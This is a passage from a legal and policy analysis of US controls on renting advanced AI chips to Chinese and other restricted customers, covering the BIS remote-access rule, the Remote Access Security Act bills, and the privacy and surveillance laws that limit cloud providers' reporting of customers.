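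Applying for a license may also carry a legal risk. BIS now says that the 2023 restriction on chips "for an entity" from China already covered rentals. If BIS is right, a data center that has served a Chinese customer since 2024 has been breaking the rules since then, and its application would be written evidence of this. Morrison Foerster calls the BIS claims about past deployments "significant but contestable".

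Operators can point to guidance of May 31, 2026, in which BIS (2026) assured bona fide data center operators who otherwise followed the export rules that they need not stop using their chips. It would be awkward for BIS to punish an operator for relying on that assurance, although they could still dispute whether the operator had otherwise followed the rules. In the same guidance, BIS confirmed that suppliers still needed a license for chips destined for companies headquartered in the listed countries, even though it wasn't enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) interprets this requirement as covering all destinations outside the United States.

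### Remote-user lists and Malaysia's disclosures

Earlier in 2026, BIS had tried a more direct way to learn who uses chips remotely. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, allows case-by-case review of licenses to export certain chips to China and Macau, which BIS had previously presumed it would refuse. The chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, conditions that Nvidia's H200 meets.

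An applicant under the January rule must give BIS a list of remote end users who are located in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The application must also describe the recipient's customer checks and physical security, and commit the receiving facility to managing and limiting the computing power it rents out for both training and running models.

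The January rule gives BIS a list of users in advance, while the November rule mostly leaves customer information with suppliers unless a transaction needs a license. The list has no minimum size, so it should include a remote user of ten chips. But the January rule applies only to companies that seek its more lenient treatment, and the list covers only users at the time of the application. The facility itself would check a customer who arrives a year later, and the published conditions don't routinely require an updated list to be sent to BIS.

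BIS expected the January rule to add 100 license applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That seems far too little time to prepare a list of remote users, a description of customer checks and detailed sales figures.

The January and November rules also seem inconsistent. The January rule has BIS presume that it will deny a license when a Chinese company wants to receive these chips at its own site in a third country, but the November rule has BIS review case by case an application to let the same company rent chips from someone else there. One possible justification is that an independent operator can cut off a tenant, while an owner controls its chips completely.

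Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centers there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Together, these figures could help officials notice missing chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them at full load would use about 7 megawatts before cooling. If a site that had imported 10,000 never used more than 3 megawatts, either most of the chips were idle or some were somewhere else. This would help against smuggling, but because the figures don't identify customers, they wouldn't reveal that a data center had rented all 10,000 chips to a Shanghai company.

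### A data center inside the United States

If a provider in Virginia rented 4,000 H100s to a company from Shanghai, the rental would be far above the threshold, and parts of the rule seem to cover it. BIS says the control applies to data centers "wherever located", and the National Law Review summary uses the phrase "anywhere in the world".

The license requirement in section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a country. Nvidia exports nothing when it delivers chips from a warehouse in Texas to Virginia. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, so a delivery from Taiwan to Virginia isn't one. The regulations define a transfer within a country as a change of use or user within the same foreign country. A provider in Virginia can therefore rent its chips to a company in Shanghai without triggering the requirement.

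Other passages support this reading. BIS's summary of the rule refers to "overseas data centers", and the press release concerns arrangements in "third countries". Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) also describes the new control as applying to operators of advanced chips at non-US data centers.

Linked data centers might be an exception. If the provider supplied the Shanghai company with 500 chips in Virginia and 400 at a linked site in Ireland, the total would be 900, which is above the threshold. A supplier shipping more chips to Ireland could then need a license, because that shipment is an export. Under this reading, "wherever located" would have a practical effect even though domestic deliveries need no license. But BIS might count only the foreign sites.

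So a Chinese company that loses its rented chips in Warsaw could look for replacements in Virginia. American providers might refuse it, and investigators could get a Virginia provider's records far more easily than a Polish one's. But section 744.24 doesn't require the Virginia provider to ask where its customer's parent company is based. The unfinished 2024 proposal on cloud customers would have required at least some such checks.

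## Whether export law covers renting out computing power

Section 744.24 leaves out the provider in Virginia because of the law BIS acts under, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). ECRA lets the government control "items", meaning goods, software and technical know-how, when they are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. When Tern Labs rents 4,000 chips, the chips stay where they are, and Tern receives only the output of its own program. BIS held for years that a rental like this was not an export.

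ECRA also gives the government some power over services, but only those of "US persons". According to BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls*, Congress authorized controls on activities that relate to weapons of mass destruction or to certain foreign military intelligence services. An American cloud company that knowingly helps a Chinese missile program may therefore need a license even if it sends no item. This power doesn't cover most of the rentals that led to the November 2026 rule, because it excludes foreign providers, such as a Malaysian cloud company, and ordinary commercial customers, such as a Beijing chatbot company.

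### What BIS told cloud companies in 2009 and 2014

In October 2008 a company asked BIS how the export rules applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied in an advisory opinion that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider ships or transmits nothing to the user. The provider also isn't the exporter of whatever the customer computes and takes away. Since the service falls outside the rules, the provider doesn't have to ask about the customer's nationality.

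The opinion has limits. A provider that sends controlled software or unpublished technical manuals to a customer is still exporting. American providers also need a license for services they know will directly assist certain weapons programs, and Treasury sanctions may separately restrict services to some countries.

One of its lesser-known answers helps BIS today. At the time, exporters could send some powerful computers abroad without applying for a license, as long as nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, either in person or over a network. BIS concluded that this condition still applied when a cloud company owned the computer, even though the cloud service itself was outside the rules. So in 2009 BIS was already restricting remote use by putting conditions on the hardware. It made an exception for clouds that spread work over so many machines that nobody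 could tell which one a user was on. An operator that reserves 1,000 AI chips for one customer would find it hard to rely on that exception.

BIS confirmed its position in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which concerned software that customers use on the provider's servers without downloading it. BIS concluded that this did not export the software, so even foreign governments could use certain encryption programs on American servers, though sending them copies might have required a license. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), this opinion let the online software industry grow without every customer interaction being treated as a possible export. The law firm cautions that the opinions depend on their particular facts and were never a complete set of rules. BIS still lists the 2009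 opinion among its advisory opinions.

### From "for an entity" to the 50% test

When BIS began restricting AI chips to China in 2022, Chinese companies could generally still rent the chips they could not buy, because of the 2009 position. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) restricted chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but the restriction didn't expressly mention rentals.

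In guidance of May 13, 2025, BIS warned that shipping chips to a foreign cloud company could require a license if the supplier knew that the company would use them to train AI models for Chinese customers and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Other guidance from that month called for exporters to look harder at data centers above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. But when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule that month, it also dropped restrictions on AI models that would have limited cloud services to China.

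Exporters also couldn't tell whether the 2023 restriction was still in force, because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the part on the most advanced chips into a different section of the regulations, as Crowell & Moring explain. BIS didn't settle this until its May 2026 guidance.

BIS went further in its November 2026 rule, stating that the 2023 restriction "is not, and has never been" limited to chips destined for Chinese companies as recipients or end users (quoted by Holland & Knight). BIS now reads "for an entity" to include chips sent on a Chinese company's behalf, for example when the company bought them, directly or indirectly, or is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data center, with more than 50% of its capacity. BIS advises anyone who broke the restriction under this reading to disclose the violation voluntarily.

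This test differs from the threshold in section 744.24 because one measures a share and the other an amount. The table shows three data centers outside the United States, each with one customer from Shanghai that rents H100s.

| Chips in the data center | Chips the Shanghai company rents | Share | 2023 restriction, as BIS now reads it | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 150 | 75% | License needed | Below the threshold (2.4 million TPP) |
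| 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% | License needed | License needed (19.2 million TPP) |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% | No license under the 50% test | License needed (64 million TPP) |

Under this reading, the owner of the smallest data center might face the most legal risk for its past conduct, while the owner of the largest could have served its customer lawfully until November 2026. It isn't clear how BIS would treat a data center with two unrelated Chinese customers that rent 40% each, because neither is the main user but together they rent 80% of it.

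### Were the rentals already forbidden?

BIS can argue that a chip may be "for" someone who never takes delivery of it. If a Singapore company builds a data center because a Chinese company has agreed to rent all of it for five years, the Chinese company gets most of what an owner would get. BIS can also say that the 2023 restriction doesn't contradict its 2009 opinion, because the opinion concerned the cloud company's service, while the restriction concerns the earlier shipment of chips to the cloud company.

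The word "for" still has a use even if it doesn't cover rentals. If a Singapore trading firm buys chips and stores them until a Chinese company sends instructions, it holds them for that company, and a rule against exports "to" Chinese companies might miss it. The 2023 restriction also doesn't mention the 50% figure, so a data center operator reading it in 2024 could not have known that renting out 45% was safe and 55% was not.

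The May 2025 guidance is also hard to reconcile with the new reading. If suppliers already needed a license whenever a Chinese company was the main user, BIS had little reason to warn them only about models for weapons or military intelligence. A defender of BIS could answer that the guidance also covered smaller customers, which the 50% test would miss. Still, a supplier who read the guidance would probably have concluded that ordinary commercial rentals were allowed.

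Lawyers who advise the industry also understood that renting out computing power was not an export. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (January 2026) states that cloud companies had built their compliance on that understanding for nearly twenty years. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) states that before November US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in restricted countries. These firms have clients who would benefit from that view, but they were also advising clients on what they could safely do, and a mistake would have been costly.

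A court could accept BIS's reading of its own regulation if the wording is truly ambiguous. But under the Supreme Court's *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), judges should not defer to a reading that causes unfair surprise. BIS would therefore have trouble penalizing an operator that rented 60% of an ordinary commercial data center to a Chinese company in 2024. It would have a better case against a supplier that knew, when it shipped the chips, that a single Chinese tenant had ordered the whole facility.

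### Whether ECRA supports the new rule

Even if BIS is wrong about 2023, it may have had the power to adopt section 744.24 in 2026. According to an older edition of part 734, which sets out what is "subject to the EAR", the part defines only how far BIS has used its legal authority, not how far that authority extends. BIS could therefore argue that the 2009 opinion, which interpreted part 734, described how BIS had chosen to use its authority and left it free to choose differently.

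BIS also wrote most of section 744.24 as a control on shipments of chips, and export controls have long depended on end use. BIS attaches similar terms to individual licenses, such as the customer checks in its January 2026 policy on chips for China. ECRA, like the regulations, counts a change in an item's end use or end user as a transfer, so a transfer can occur without the chips in Warsaw moving.

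It is hard to decide who the end user of a rented chip is. If the end user is the data center, which owns the chip and keeps it running, a new tenant doesn't change the end user. BIS would then have to treat renting to restricted companies as a different end use from renting to anyone else, although the machines do the same work for both. According to WilmerHale, the rule appears to expand BIS's authority because it in effect regulates a service that foreign companies provide. The firm says it is unclear whether ECRA supports every part of the rule.

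BIS's legal case is probably weakest for the 90-day deadline on existing rentals. Suppose a data center received its chips in 2024, has served the same Beijing company ever since, and buys nothing new. It makes no export or reexport, and it makes no transfer because neither the use nor the user has changed. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't say which prohibition the required license would lift. This may be why BIS threatens such operators with export restrictions on later shipments, which it can impose without showing that the old rental broke the law.

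BIS's support for new legislation also makes its reading of ECRA less persuasive. According to WilmerHale, BIS had advocated the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the statute to change. Senator Dave McCormick, one of the bill's sponsors, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners train AI models on controlled chips remotely (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). A court would give this only modest weight, because a senator's remark in 2025 is poor evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and agencies sometimes ask for clear authority to do what they arguably can do already. But BIS's support for the bill still hurts its case, because it can no longer count on judges to defer to its reading.

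### Two versions of the Remote Access Security Act

The House and Senate bills would both add "remote access" to the activities that the Export Control Reform Act lets the government control, but they define the term very differently. Either bill would settle most of the argument about whether export law covers renting out computing power in the future. The House passed its *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. Senators McCormick, Wyden, Cotton and Coons introduced the Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), S. 3519, on December 17, 2025.

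| Clause | H.R. 2683 (House) | S. 3519 (Senate) |
|---|---|---|
| Means of access | Any network connection, including the internet or a cloud service | IaaS, as the US standards institute NIST defines it |
| Who gains access | Any foreign person | A "foreign person of concern" |
| Which items | Any item under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Where the user is | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
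| Risk the Secretary of Commerce must find | Use of the item "could pose a serious risk" | Use "has demonstrated a serious risk" through software |
| Intent | Purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent access | Not part of the definition |
| Expiry | None | Ten years after enactment |

US export jurisdiction covers far more items than the Commerce Control List, which names particular products, including advanced AI chips. Latham & Watkins explain that the jurisdiction also covers everything located in the United States, all American-made items abroad, and some foreign-made ones. The House version would let BIS regulate remote use of an ordinary office server, although the Secretary would first have to find a serious risk.

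The Senate's definition of "foreign person of concern" includes the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, companies located or headquartered in those countries, and companies whose ultimate parent is there. It also includes any person "subject to the jurisdiction" of one of those governments, which could be read to include or exclude a Chinese citizen living in London. The Senate version lists four countries and counts Macau as part of China, while section 744.24 lists 22 countries plus Macau. But because the Senate version includes companies located in China, it would cover an American company's Beijing subsidiary, which section 744.24 does not restrict.

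The Senate version's examples of serious risk include training AI models that make weapons of mass destruction much easier to build or that evade human control, using tools for offensive cyber operations, and surveillance that undermines human rights. The words "such as" introduce these examples, so the Secretary could act on other risks. But all the AI examples concern training, whereas section 744.24 also targets running finished models.

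Both versions would let BIS regulate the provider in Virginia, because its chips are under US jurisdiction and the customer uses them from outside the United States, in Shanghai. The versions differ if the Shanghai company sends an engineer to California to work on the Virginia chips from there. The House version covers this if the engineer counts as a foreign person, but the Senate version excludes access from inside the United States.

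Suppose a company in Chengdu translates its contracts by sending them over the internet to a model host in Virginia. Under the House version, BIS could probably require a license, because the company is a foreign person using chips in Virginia through a network connection. The host might object that its customer has access to a model, not to a chip, and the bill doesn't define "access". But that distinction fits poorly with a bill that covers "any network connection".

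Under the Senate version, BIS could not require a license because the Chengdu company isn't using IaaS. It can only send text to a model the host has chosen. If it instead rented a server with the same type of chip and installed a freely available translation model, it would get much the same translations but would be using IaaS, and BIS could restrict the rental after finding a demonstrated risk.

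The House version would cover a rival in Berlin that used the same host, but the Senate's would not. A provider would need to know whether a customer is foreign under the House bill, or whether it has ties to any of four countries under the Senate's. Neither bill requires identity checks, records or reports. BIS would have to write regulations first, and Latham & Watkins point out that the bills let it choose which items, users and uses need a license. At least for the services it covered, a license requirement would still end the 2009 position that a provider need not ask where its customer comes from.

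### Congress, the comment period and the courts

The House first passed a version of the bill, H.R. 8152, in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its successor 51 to 0 in April 2025. In March 2026 Latham & Watkins gave the successor "a fair chance" of becoming law, but it was still in the Senate Banking Committee. The Senate had not passed it by the time of the November rule.

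The annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, would be an obvious way to pass the Remote Access Security Act. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed on December 3, 2026, to add three chip bills to the defense bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. Senator Elizabeth Warren said they would stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and tag exported chips to show where they go. The Remote Access Security Act is not among the three. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

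The bill has not become law, so nobody can be prosecuted under it, but it has already influenced business. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that Nvidia has warned buyers of its chips about possible prosecution under the bill and will no longer sell to those that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. This limit matches the share that BIS uses in its reading of the 2023 restriction, so a data center that meets Nvidia's condition also avoids the most disputed part of BIS's claim.

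No company appears to have sued over the November rule by early December. Challenging it in court would be harder than challenging most regulations, because ECRA exempts BIS from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that companies normally use to challenge an agency. A company would have to argue that BIS had acted outside its statute or the Constitution, or wait for a penalty and make that argument in its defense. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider raising concerns with BIS directly or in comments before the January deadline. BIS can change the rule in response, but only Congress can expand its authority.

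## Privacy law for cloud records compared with bank records

Even if Congress settles that BIS can regulate the rental of computing power, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 would make it hard to have American cloud companies report their customers as banks do. The act generally forbids companies that offer communication or computing services to the public from voluntarily giving customer records to the government. The privacy law for bank records, by contrast, allows the reports that banks file.

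The 1986 law restricts reporting to the government but not the other bank-style duties, because a provider can check a passport, trace a company's owners and store the results for years without telling the government anything. CDT therefore accepted that the record-keeping in Commerce's January 2024 proposal was legal under the Act, and objected on legal grounds only to the mandatory reports on AI training. It did think that keeping data on every foreign customer for two years was out of proportion to the risk.

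### Secrecy and immunity for banks

A bank may not tell a customer about a suspicious activity report (SAR). Since 2001 the ban has also covered government officials who know of the report, unless their duties require them to disclose it, according to a federal rulemaking text on vLex. FinCEN's *Disclosure Prohibited*, a page for money services businesses, instructs anyone who receives a subpoena for a SAR to refuse and to notify FinCEN, unless the request comes from FinCEN, a regulator or a law enforcement agency. A customer who sues over a closed account therefore can't use the case to find out whether the bank reported him.

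Congress gave banks immunity for these reports in 1992, according to ACAMS Today, a magazine for anti-money-laundering staff. Under 31 U.S.C. 5318(g)(3), quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Liability shield*, an institution that reports a possible violation "shall not be liable to any person" under federal or state law for the report or for failing to tell the customer. The immunity also covers voluntary reports, so it protects a bank that reports a $900 transfer even though its duty to report starts at $5,000. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether a bank must have suspected the customer in good faith to be immune.

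The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 allows banks to send the government suspicious activity reports and routine cash reports. The Act generally requires a federal agency that wants a customer's bank records to use a subpoena, a search warrant, a formal written request or the customer's written permission. The agency must usually notify the customer, who can object in court. But the Act lets a bank tell an agency that it has information about a possible crime, and it exempts any disclosure that another federal law or regulation requires.

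The 1978 Act also protects only individuals and partnerships of up to five people. Tern Labs, as a company, would get nothing from it.

### The ban on volunteering cloud records

The Stored Communications Act covers two kinds of provider, and one company can be both. An electronic communication service lets users send or receive electronic communications, as an email company does. A remote computing service offers the public "computer storage or processing services" over an electronic communications system.

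Under section 2702 of title 18, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*, a provider to the public generally may not disclose to anyone the contents of what customers send or store, such as code, data and messages. The provider also may not disclose records about a customer, such as names, payment details and logs of use, to a governmental entity.

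Both bans have exceptions. The provider can disclose with the customer's consent, in response to proper legal process, when it must do so to protect its own rights or property, or when it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. A customer can sue a provider that knowingly breaks the rules. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) examines the major American AI companies' written policies on when to refer a user's conversations to the authorities without being asked.

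The Stored Communications Act protects companies as well as individuals. Tern could sue a cloud provider that gave Tern's name to the Commerce Department without a legal basis, but it would have no claim under the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 against a bank that did the same.

The Act limits when providers may give customer records to a "governmental entity", which means an American federal, state or local body. It doesn't stop providers from sharing those records with each other. Two cloud companies could compare customer lists and discover that one developer was splitting a training run between them, though contracts, antitrust law or foreign privacy law might discourage this. An American provider could apparently also volunteer a customer's name to a foreign ministry, but not to the Commerce Department.

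When officials want something from a provider, section 2703 determines what they need:

| Information | Process that officials need |
|---|---|
| Name, address, means of payment, length and type of service, session times | Subpoena |
| Other records, such as detailed connection logs | Court order, based on specific facts that make the records relevant to a criminal investigation |
| Contents, such as code, data and prompts | In practice, a search warrant |

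The last row simplifies the statute. Under some readings, officials can still get contents without a warrant if they are more than 180 days old or the user has already opened them. In *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, Pell and Salgado (2026) propose replacing these distinctions with a single warrant rule.

The Act doesn't mention chip-hours. The government can probably get the basic facts of a rental with a subpoena, since the records the Act makes available that way include the type of service and the length of sessions. It probably needs a court order for a minute-by-minute log of traffic between machines, which would be better evidence that a customer was training a model. CDT thinks it may also need one for the IP address records in the 2024 proposal.

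### GPU rental firms, model hosts and landlords

A firm that rents out AI chips over the internet to anyone who pays is almost certainly a remote computing service under the Stored Communications Act. Congress had an early version of this business in mind. The 1986 Senate report (copy on Justia) describes businesses that send their records to remote computers. Salgado and Litt (2024) point out in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* that Commerce's definition of IaaS is also very close to the Act's wording.

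The words "to the public" may exclude some of the largest facilities. Courts have held that a company's internal email system doesn't serve the public. By the same reasoning, a data center built for a single AI developer may fall outside the Act, even if the developer pays billions of dollars in rent. A cloud company that sells to anyone but has one giant customer is harder to exclude, because it still serves the public.

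The Act covers model hosts less clearly, since it predates chatbots by decades. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that prompts and responses are contents of electronic communications and that AI companies are one or both of the Act's kinds of provider. Courts have long treated what users type into search engines and web forms as contents, even though a computer receives it. The federal government seems to agree. A Homeland Security agent cited section 2703 when seeking a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may simply have copied standard wording. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Lawyers on a panel that Perkins Coie summarized also thought many chatbots were likely both kinds of provider.

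A host that reuses its customers' text might have weaker privacy obligations. The ban on disclosing contents held by a remote computing service doesn't apply if the provider is authorized to access them for purposes other than storage or processing, according to the copy of the Act published by the law firm Combs Waterkotte. In July 2024 a California appeals court used similar reasoning to deny protection to messages on social media platforms. An article in Lawfare criticized the decision for upsetting decades of settled understanding. If other courts followed the ruling, a model host that trained on customers' prompts could lose the duty to keep them private. The ban on giving customer records to the government has no such exception.

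A data-center landlord's tenants run their own machines, so the landlord provides neither processing nor communication. The Act wouldn't stop it from telling the government who its tenants are or how much power they use, although a lease might. If it also sells internet connections, it is probably a communication service for that part of its business.

| Business | Status under the Act | Can it volunteer a customer's name to the US government? |
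|---|---|---|
| GPU rental firm open to the public | Remote computing service | Only under an exception |
| Data center serving one developer | Possibly outside | Unsettled |
| Model host open to the public | Remote computing service, and probably also a communication service | Only under an exception |
| Data-center landlord | Outside, except for any internet service it sells | Yes, subject to its contracts |
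| Company that leases out chips but doesn't run them | Outside | Yes, subject to its contracts |

So the businesses that know most about how customers use AI chips have the least freedom to report them.

### A suspicious customer at a bank and at a cloud provider

Calder Analytics, a hypothetical two-month-old Delaware company, receives $600,000 in four wire transfers from firms in three countries. The next day it pays a cloud provider in Virginia $590,000 to rent 512 H100s for 24 days, at $2 per chip-hour. Calder tells its bank and the cloud provider that it forecasts shipping traffic.

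The bank's compliance officer asks for contracts that explain the wires, but receives an invoice with a false address. The bank files a SAR that names Calder, the four senders and the cloud provider, and Calder doesn't find out. An investigator who searches FinCEN's database can then ask the bank for the documents behind the report without a subpoena, because FinCEN's rules treat them as part of the filing.

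The cloud provider has better evidence about the computing. The traffic between the machines looks like large language model training, and Calder's engineers log in during office hours in Shanghai. The provider suspects that Calder is a front for a company there. But it has no duty to report, and section 2702 probably forbids it to give BIS Calder's name, because Calder hasn't consented and has paid its bill, and nobody is in immediate danger. The provider can close the account or warn a competitor. It could also describe the pattern to BIS without identifying Calder and wait for a subpoena, but even that carries some risk, because the Act protects any information "pertaining to" a customer.

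BIS can issue administrative subpoenas under the export control statute, which would be enough to get Calder's name, address and payment details. It must first know where to send one, and here the bank's SAR would help because it lists the cloud provider as the recipient of the money. The provider could then tell Calder about the subpoena unless a court ordered it not to.

Small changes to the facts would give the provider more freedom to report Calder. If Calder had paid with stolen cards, the provider could go to the FBI to protect its own property. If the rented machines were attacking a hospital's network, the emergency exception might apply. A customer who quietly trains a model for a hidden buyer is harder to report than one who harms the provider or puts lives at risk.

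### How Congress has allowed providers to report

Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A, a cloud provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must already report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. The duty covers both kinds of provider in the Stored Communications Act, so it probably applies to a GPU rental firm. The largest providers can face fines of up to $1 million for repeatedly and willfully failing to report.

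Congress paired the duty to report child sexual abuse material with other provisions that support it. Section 2702 has an exception that permits these reports, and another section gives providers limited immunity from lawsuits. Providers must report material they actually know about, but the law doesn't require them to search for it. A compute law could also combine a duty, an exception and immunity. Defining what triggers a report would be harder, because training a large model, unlike possessing abuse images, isn't a crime in itself.

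The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies voluntarily share signs of cyberattacks with the government and each other "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which overrides section 2702, and it protects them from liability. They must first remove personal information that they know isn't directly related to the threat. A cloud provider could use the act to report the addresses of machines that were attacking someone, but training a model, even for a concealed buyer, isn't a sign of an attack.

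The 2015 cyber threat-sharing law is in force until December 11, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House version of the annual defense bill would extend it through 2035, and 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep that provision. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks and utilities are among the industries in favor. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

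Adding compute providers to the Bank Secrecy Act's list of financial institutions would give them the Act's immunity for the reports they file. Section 5318(g)(3) protects reports against claims under "any law", and a court would probably read that to include the Stored Communications Act. Cloud companies that now tell customers about government demands unless a court forbids it would also have to keep their own reports secret from customers.

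### Whether emergency powers could override the ban

The training reports in Commerce's 2024 proposal would have included customers' names, addresses and payment details, which section 2702 protects. Commerce based the proposal on IEEPA, the emergency-powers law, and didn't discuss the conflict with section 2702.

Salgado and Litt conclude that a regulation or executive order can't override a statute, and that IEEPA's general powers don't displace the Stored Communications Act, a more specific law on customer records that Congress passed nine years later. After the September 11 attacks, Congress added the Act's exception for danger of death or serious injury, but it didn't add one for national emergencies the president declares. CDT adds that serving foreign cloud customers doesn't come close to the kind of emergency the exception covers.

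The objection also comes from outside the industry. Salgado used to run Google's dealings with law enforcement, but Litt was the top lawyer for the US intelligence agencies. Technology trade groups such as SIIA (2024) and BSA raised the same conflict, as did the Global Network Initiative, a human rights coalition, in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service*.

Commerce could respond that IEEPA expressly lets the president require "any person" to keep records and furnish reports on the transactions it covers. IEEPA also protects people from liability for what they do in good faith to comply with its regulations, so a provider that filed the reports might be safe from lawsuits even if Commerce had no power to demand them. But that protection wouldn't help Commerce much against a provider that refused to file and challenged the rule. A court could give effect to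 both laws by letting Commerce require reports from businesses outside the 1986 Act and use subpoenas for the rest, which is close to what CDT suggested. The critics seem to have the better argument, although no court has ruled on the question.

The conflict may extend to the proposal's yearly list of foreign resellers, since a reseller is a customer. But reporting totals, such as the number of foreign accounts, should not conflict with the law because totals identify nobody.

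Commerce might try to use the consent exception by requiring providers to write consent to reporting into their contracts. A court might accept this, since customers agree to many things in standard terms. Or it might find that customers who must consent to get any service haven't really consented, especially if the government dictated the clause.

BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access mostly avoids the problem, because it makes chip suppliers keep the records. A manufacturer that sells chips to a Polish data center provides no computing service to that data center's customers, so section 2702 doesn't protect the information the manufacturer collects about them. An American cloud company that needs a license to serve a Shanghai customer from its own site in Ireland would have to name the customer to BIS, but the customer would have a strong reason to consent.

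### Section 702 and the data center

Intelligence agencies have had a separate way to get information from cloud companies under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008. It let them collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States with the help of an "electronic communication service provider". A special court approved the general procedures each year, and the government then chose its targets, an estimated 349,823 in 2025, without a court order for each. Unlike a bank that files a suspicious activity report, the provider doesn't decide whom to report.

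The 2008 definition covered telephone companies, both kinds of provider in the Stored Communications Act, and any other "communication" provider with access to communications in transit or storage. A GPU rental firm could therefore already fall within it as a remote computing service, but a data-center landlord was less clearly covered.

An unnamed company challenged an order under section 702, and in 2022 the FISA court ruled that the definition didn't cover the service in question. The review court agreed in 2023. According to ZwillGen's *FISC-R Rules that Unnamed Company Is Not Subject to FISA Section 702* (2023), the judges considered only that service, not the company's other activities, and found that it didn't give users the ability to send or receive communications. The government also argued that the company had "access" to communications in the ordinary sense of the word, but the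 review court gave the term a narrower, technical meaning.

The published opinions do not disclose what the company does. People familiar with the case said it was a data center, according to NCJA's *Privacy advocates dispute data center provision in wiretap bill*. The public part of the dispute did not concern remote computing services. That would make sense if the company supplied space or equipment and left the processing to its tenants.

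In April 2024, Congress widened the definition to include any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Congress excluded hotels and other public accommodations, homes, community facilities and restaurants. Read literally, the new wording covers almost every business in the AI supply chain, including the landlord and the leasing company that owns Tern's chips, if they have access to the machines. EFF, a digital rights group, warned that the wording could cover maintenance workers.

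The Brennan Center, which opposed the change, says the administration chose such broad wording so that nobody could infer what type of company had won the case. The Senate Intelligence Committee tried to limit the effect in the Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024). It said that it intended the definition to cover only the type of provider in the case, that very few such companies existed, and that the Justice Department would report to Congress every six months on how the definition was used. A court might consider the statement if the statute's wording were ambiguous, but the statute doesn't contain that limit. A customer-identification law with the same wording would leave landlords unsure whether they had to identify their tenants' customers.

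Section 702 and its provider definition lapsed on June 12, 2026. Orders already in force continue until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), and providers that comply remain protected from lawsuits. A company can still challenge an order before the FISA court, which can hold it in contempt if it refuses to obey. The court reportedly gave its last yearly approval in March 2026. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). After that, the government would generally need an individual court order for each target.

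The House voted 235 to 191 in April to renew the program until 2029, but in June the Senate refused to take up the bill, 47 to 52. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Senator Mark Warner now sees a larger bill as the only way to pass a renewal this year. The main dispute is whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. The definition of a provider is a smaller issue, but one Senate bill, S. 3893, would end the 2024 change to it, according to the text on govinfo.

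## Court limits on compelled records: banks, hotels and online platforms

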